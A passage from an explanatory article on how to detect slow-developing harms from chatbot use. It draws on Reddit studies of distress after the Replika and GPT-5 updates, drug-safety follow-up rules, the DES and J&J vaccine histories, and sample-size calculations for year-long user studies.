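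Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues used two updates in this way in a 2026 study published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and the companion app Replika, written in the 30 days before and after each update. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which reportedly had a colder manner.

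A language model classified the posts, and two of the researchers checked 350 of them by hand, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026, in Spanish). The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. It stayed high on the Replika forum for 29 of the 30 days. On the ChatGPT forum it peaked immediately and fell faster, but was still above its earlier level at the end of the month.

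Users described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The researchers also ran seven surveys with 1,452 people. In the main one, active Replika users imagined losing their companion and expected to grieve more than they would for a car, a favourite app or any other listed object, but less than for a pet.

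For slow effects, the most useful result may be that an interruption exposed attachments that had formed earlier. Before the update, someone deeply attached to a companion might have posted cheerfully about it every day. The researchers could discover that attachment within hours of the update, whether it had taken two weeks or two years to form, but they couldn't tell which from the same posts.

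De Freitas concludes that the harm comes from companies abruptly breaking the bond, not from the bond itself. It is plausible that the break causes harm, but a study of what happens when a bond breaks can't show that the bond was harmless. Showing that would require comparing attached users with similar people who never became attached, over the months before the update.

The percentages also describe posts, not people. Suppose a forum normally has 1,000 posts a day, 130 of them negative. If people who rarely post added 400 complaints and nothing else changed, 38% of the posts would be negative, the same as after the Replika update. The 38% figure therefore doesn't show that 38% of Replika users were unhappy, or that regular members of the forum felt worse. De Freitas acknowledges that people on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users, and that the study detects words associated with distress,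 not clinical diagnoses.

Some complaints had other causes. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events" involving real mourning* describes a separate analysis of 1,482 posts from the campaign to bring back GPT-4o. About 27% showed emotional attachment, but the researcher thought users protested collectively mainly because OpenAI had forced the change on them. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for some paying users after the protests, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Posts from the month after GPT-5's launch may therefore mix reactions to losing the model with reactions to getting it back.

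The reaction on the ChatGPT forum may have faded faster than the one on the Replika forum because OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's users discovered the change only after it happened. But Replika is mainly for companionship and ChatGPT is for general use, and the two updates removed different things, so these two cases can't show whether the advance notice made the difference.

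Comparing only the weeks before and after an update also can't rule out the effects of other events at the time. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by adding three forums that changes to AI companions did not directly affect, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. For each change, the study used the previous 90 days and these comparison forums to estimate how posts would have developed without it, then measured how far the next 14 days departed from that estimate. The data covered 19 changes, with 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums.

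Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Changes that took away more of what the relationship had relied on produced larger increases in several of these, including suicidal expression. This is better evidence than two updates without a comparison. But Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut off access to the companion completely or they could document a negative reaction from users, so the results can't show how often a typical update upsets people.

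Neither study could have found a harm that takes months to develop after an update. Extending the period to six months would help, but the longer the researchers wait, the more other things change, including the model.

Changes that reach only some users allow a better comparison over longer periods. According to Releasebot, OpenAI made GPT-6's replies less flattering on its free and Go plans in October 2026 but left the main model on Plus and Pro unchanged. The two groups of users may differ in many ways, so researchers would compare how much each group changed. If reliance on the chatbot fell from 8% to 6% among free and Go users and from 5% to 4.5% among Plus and Pro users, the estimated effect of the update would be a fall of 1.5 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update.

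Age limits could serve the same purpose. Do and colleagues describe how Character.AI first restricted users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day, then ended their access to open-ended chats. People just under and just over 18 are otherwise very similar, so differences that emerged between them in the following months could show the effect of losing the chatbot. Teenagers who lied about their age or moved to another service would make the comparison less reliable.

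De Freitas and colleagues recommend that companies reduce the distress by introducing updates gradually and keeping older versions available. That would remove the sharp break their own study relied on, but it could allow a better experiment. If a company chose at random which users got the new version first, those still waiting would be a fair comparison group until they got it too. A study of a six-month effect would require some users to wait six months.

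## How many users must be followed, and for how long?

Drug regulators set the number of people and the length of follow-up separately. In 1994 the regulators of Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on a guideline, ICH E1, for drugs that patients take for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. The European Medicines Agency's *Note for Guidance on Population Exposure* (1995) gives three figures.

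| Patients | Length of treatment | What regulators want to learn | Upper limit if nobody has the side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any, however short | How often common side effects occur, such as those that reach 1% of patients within three months | 0.2% |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | Whether common side effects become more or less frequent, and whether delayed ones affect 0.5% to 5% of patients | 1% to 0.5% |
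| 100 | One year | Whether serious harm appears only after six months, or grows with time | 3% |

The last column comes from the rule of three (3/100, for example, is 3%), and only the 3% figure appears in the guideline. A drug that seriously injured one patient in 50 each year would still have a 13% chance of seriously injuring none of 100 patients followed for a year, and one that injured one in 10,000 would have a 99% chance.

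The regulators wanted more patients followed for six months than for a year because most known side effects first appear, and are most frequent, in the first few months. They still asked for a year's data because they worried that some side effects might appear later or become more frequent over time. They conceded that the number 100 was largely a judgement, based on the chance of detecting a problem and on what was practical. The guideline is not law, and the FDA's copy, *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), carries a notice that it does not bind the agency.

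Companies need more patients, longer follow-up or both if there is reason to expect late harm, such as a result in animals, experience with a related drug, or the way the body handles the new one. They may also need more patients if the drug's benefit is small, if healthy people will take it as a precaution, or if it might add cases of an illness that is already common.

A chatbot would probably fall under several of these exceptions. Many of its users are healthy, and poor sleep and low mood are common among people who don't use it. In the four-week trial, people became sadder at parting from a chatbot, which is the kind of evidence from a related product that would justify a longer study.

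### How well new medicines met the figures

*Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) examined 200 medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010. Excluding drugs for rare diseases, 84 were for chronic use. Of these, 69 met the six-month figure and 67 met the one-year figure, counting only medicines with at least 1,000 patients in total.

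The researchers judged the figures too low to detect long-term harm and proposed following 1,000 to 1,500 people long-term. If 1,500 people completed a year without a case, the upper limit would fall from 3% to 0.2%, which is still 20 times the one-in-10,000 rate in the chatbot dependence example.

Duijnhoven and colleagues didn't want companies to finish every long study before approval, because larger trials are expensive and delay new drugs. Their example is rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. About 36 in 10,000 patients in the comparison groups had a heart attack, and a 2007 analysis of many trials estimated that the drug raised the odds by 43%. A single trial would have needed about 30,000 patients in each group to detect that increase.

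In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) repeated the count for 2011 to 2023. Of 154 comparable medicines, 83 (54%) met the six-month figure, down from 82% in the earlier count. Much of that fall comes from missing data, because the researchers found no usable number of patients treated for six months for 57 medicines and recorded them as not meeting the figure. Among medicines with a known number, the share with at least 300 patients at six months fell only from 92% to 86%. The share with at least 100 patients at one year was about 95% in both periods.

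Total person-time can hide how long individuals were exposed. The approval reports for some medicines gave only total patient-years, so nobody could tell how many patients had taken the drug for six months.

Follow-up may also have to continue after people stop using a product. Picato, a gel for a skin condition, gained approval in 2012 after trials in 1,165 patients, none of whom used it for more than three days. It left the market in 2020 because of a higher incidence of skin cancer. Bouwman and colleagues blame the short exposure in the trials. But researchers might have found the cancers without longer treatment if they had kept checking the same patients for several years.

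### A clotting disorder and a cancer

On 27 February 2021 the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's single-dose COVID-19 vaccine. Health officials recommended a pause 45 days later, on 13 April, after six recipients developed blood clots in the brain and low platelet counts. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 confirmed cases of the disorder in about 8 million doses by 21 April. Symptoms began 6 to 15 days after vaccination.

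*CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization* (Farizo, Nair and Marks, 2022) reports 60 cases by March 2022, or 3.23 per million doses, and nine deaths. In the trial before authorisation, 21,895 people received the vaccine, and the median follow-up was eight weeks. That was long enough to observe a reaction that starts within about two weeks, but at the reported rate, the expected number of cases in a trial of that size was only 0.07. One case occurred, though investigators couldn't determine whether the vaccine had caused it. For a 95% chance of at least one case, the trial would have needed about 930,000 vaccinated people, which is how many the public campaign vaccinated about every five days.

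A large number of exposures revealed this harm quickly because the symptoms appeared soon afterward and were an unusual combination. European doctors had also just reported similar cases after AstraZeneca's vaccine.

Even so, the early cases gave an incomplete picture. Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, report 54 cases by the end of August 2021, including 39 in people vaccinated before the pause. Officials knew of only 15 cases when they recommended resuming vaccination on 23 April. All 15 were women, but 17 of the 54 were men. The FDA described a causal link as plausible in April and concluded only in December that the evidence supported one.

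Diethylstilbestrol, the synthetic oestrogen in Rothman's example, harmed a much larger share of the people exposed to it, yet the harm took decades to find. American doctors prescribed it to pregnant women from 1940 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*. About one in 1,000 of these women's daughters developed clear cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the vagina or cervix, which is roughly 300 times the rate of the clotting disorder per vaccine dose. Researchers found the link only in 1971, after the drug had reached an estimated 5 to 10 million American mothers and children.

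*Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) cites registry data in which cases peak at age 20, with a smaller peak at 42. Once the daughters reached the age when the cancer tends to appear, eight patients were enough to reveal the link. They were aged 15 to 22, and their hospital had never diagnosed this cancer in that age group. Seven of their mothers had taken the drug, compared with none of the mothers of 32 young women without the cancer.

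A common disease would have been much harder to link to the drug. Studies of breast cancer after age 40, for example, have disagreed. Some found nearly double the usual risk among exposed daughters, while a European one found no difference.

Even with long follow-up, a study needs enough exposed people to detect a rare harm. One group of 4,822 exposed daughters had four cases of clear cell adenocarcinoma, compared with 0.15 expected, and White and colleagues think the group may be too small to monitor such a rare cancer. They instead used registries covering more than 90% of the US population, but these don't record whose mothers took the drug. They therefore had to treat every woman born from 1947 to 1971 as potentially exposed, although only a small fraction had been exposed, which could hide much of the effect. The National Cancer Institute warns that in most cases it may now be impossible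 to confirm whether a mother took the drug.

### Thirty thousand users for a year

Suppose a developer wants to exclude, with 95% confidence, a harm that affects one user in 10,000 within a year. The rule of three gives

users = 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000,

and all of them have to complete the year without a case.

Researchers should plan for more than 30,000 users. A single confirmed case raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 47,000 users to exclude the same rate. Researchers may also miss some cases, and participants drop out. The year-long survey of Character.AI users lost 63% of them. If a study loses 60% of its participants and researchers recognise half of the cases among those who stay, it has to start with five times as many people.

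| Harm to exclude within a year | Users who complete the year, with no case | Users to recruit if 60% leave and half the cases go unrecognised |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 million |

A large developer has enough users for such a study. ChatGPT recently gained about 100 million users in 30 days. If 1% of such newcomers agreed to take part, 150,000 people would join in less than five days. The study would still need another year, and faster recruitment could shorten it by only a few days.

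Researchers also need a comparison group when an outcome has a background rate. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that detecting a doubling in the rate of an outcome that normally affects one person in 1,000 requires about 23,500 people in each group. For an outcome that normally affects one in 5,000, it requires about 118,000 in each group.

### How such a study could work

The developer would invite a random sample of new users when they sign up, because a study of existing users would miss changes in the first weeks of use. Before they begin regular use, participants would answer questions about their sleep, mood, loneliness and time with other people. Some would also take a test of a skill they might stop practising. They would repeat these measures after one, three, six and 12 months, whether or not they still used the chatbot. A smaller group could continue for several more years,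 since finding no harm in the first year would not rule out harm in the third.

The comparison group is the hardest part to arrange. There may be few people left who have never used AI, and those who avoid it probably differ from users in other ways. Paying people to abstain worked for two weeks at $80 each. At that rate, a year would cost about $2,100 per person, or $21 million for 10,000 people, and many would probably start using AI again.

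A developer could more easily assign participants at random to two versions of the product, such as one with memory of earlier conversations and one without. This would be a fair test of memory, but it wouldn't show how either group would have fared without a chatbot. The European Medicines Agency guideline describes the same limit in trials that compare two drugs without a placebo. The developer could also do both, with a large comparison between versions and a small group paid to abstain.

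The study would need a dated record of each participant's hours, messages, settings and model versions. Researchers studying diethylstilbestrol had to look for exposure records decades later, and those records often no longer existed. A developer can log the chatbot data automatically, but only for its own product, so participants would have to report their use of other chatbots.

The developer should decide in advance which early signs it will act on. Suppose 30,000 people in each group answer the three-month survey, and 10% of the comparison group report much worse sleep. A difference of 0.75 percentage points between the groups would then be about three standard deviations, which would rarely happen by chance. The developer could commit to suspending the feature for new users at that point and asking clinicians to examine the worst cases. That response would come nine months before the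 study could rule out the rare, severe harm.

Acting early can also do harm. After officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, the share of Americans willing to take it fell from 49% to 19%, according to MacNeil and colleagues. They estimated with a model that resuming its use for six months would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths from COVID-19, compared with 26 expected cases of the clotting disorder. A rule for a chatbot should therefore start with limited steps, such as withholding a feature from new users, unless the early cases are severe.

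### Privacy and missing participants

Following people for a year means linking their chatbot use to sensitive information about their health. The researchers could find out someone's hours of use and model versions without reading the conversations. An independent institute could hold the link between usage records and health data, so the developer never sees an individual's medical details. Participants should be able to withdraw without losing access to the chatbot.

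Privacy rules can still interrupt long studies. White and colleagues report that fewer doctors sent cases to the main registry of clear cell adenocarcinoma after a US medical privacy law took effect in 2003, just as many exposed daughters were reaching middle age. A chatbot study should therefore ask users at the start for consent to contact them later and use their health records.

Asking for consent may also skew the sample, because the 1% of users who agree may be healthier or more trusting than the rest. Comparing the two groups' age, usage and rate of closing accounts would reveal some of the differences.

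Dropout can cause larger errors. Suppose 150,000 people join a study, 90,000 leave, and researchers find no cases among the other 60,000. Even if the researchers recognise only half of all cases, finding none rules out a rate of one in 10,000 or higher among those who stayed. But if 90 of the people who left had been harmed, the rate in the whole group would be six in 10,000. Hospital and death records could reveal the most serious outcomes among those who left. To find milder harms, researchers would need to call a random sample of them.

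### What developers have to do now

The EU AI Act requires monitoring and incident reporting, but it doesn't require developers to follow a set number of users for a set time. When its rules for high-risk systems take effect, providers of products such as software that screens job applicants will have to collect performance data throughout the system's lifetime. If a developer treated every new model as a new system, that lifetime could be less than six months, as with GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT.

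Under the same rules, providers will generally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if someone has died. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. These deadlines limit only the time between learning of an incident and reporting it, so they can't shorten the months or years before anyone recognises a harm that develops slowly.

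As passed, California's 2025 companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those counts could show a change in the number of crises, but not whether the same people got worse over time. Voluntary promises can also leave out changes in users' health. Anthropic's soak periods, for example, are meant to catch a decline in the model's intelligence.

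Drug law offers a closer model. Since 2005, European companies have had to prepare a risk management plan for each new medicine, listing its known and possible risks and any important information still missing. The list for a new chatbot feature could begin by noting that nobody has yet used the feature for six months. Under legislation adopted in 2010, European regulators can also require a company to study a drug's safety after approval. Such a requirement needs a deadline and someone to enforce it. Duijnhoven and colleagues cite a review of these studies in the United States, which found that companies often started or completed them late, if at all.
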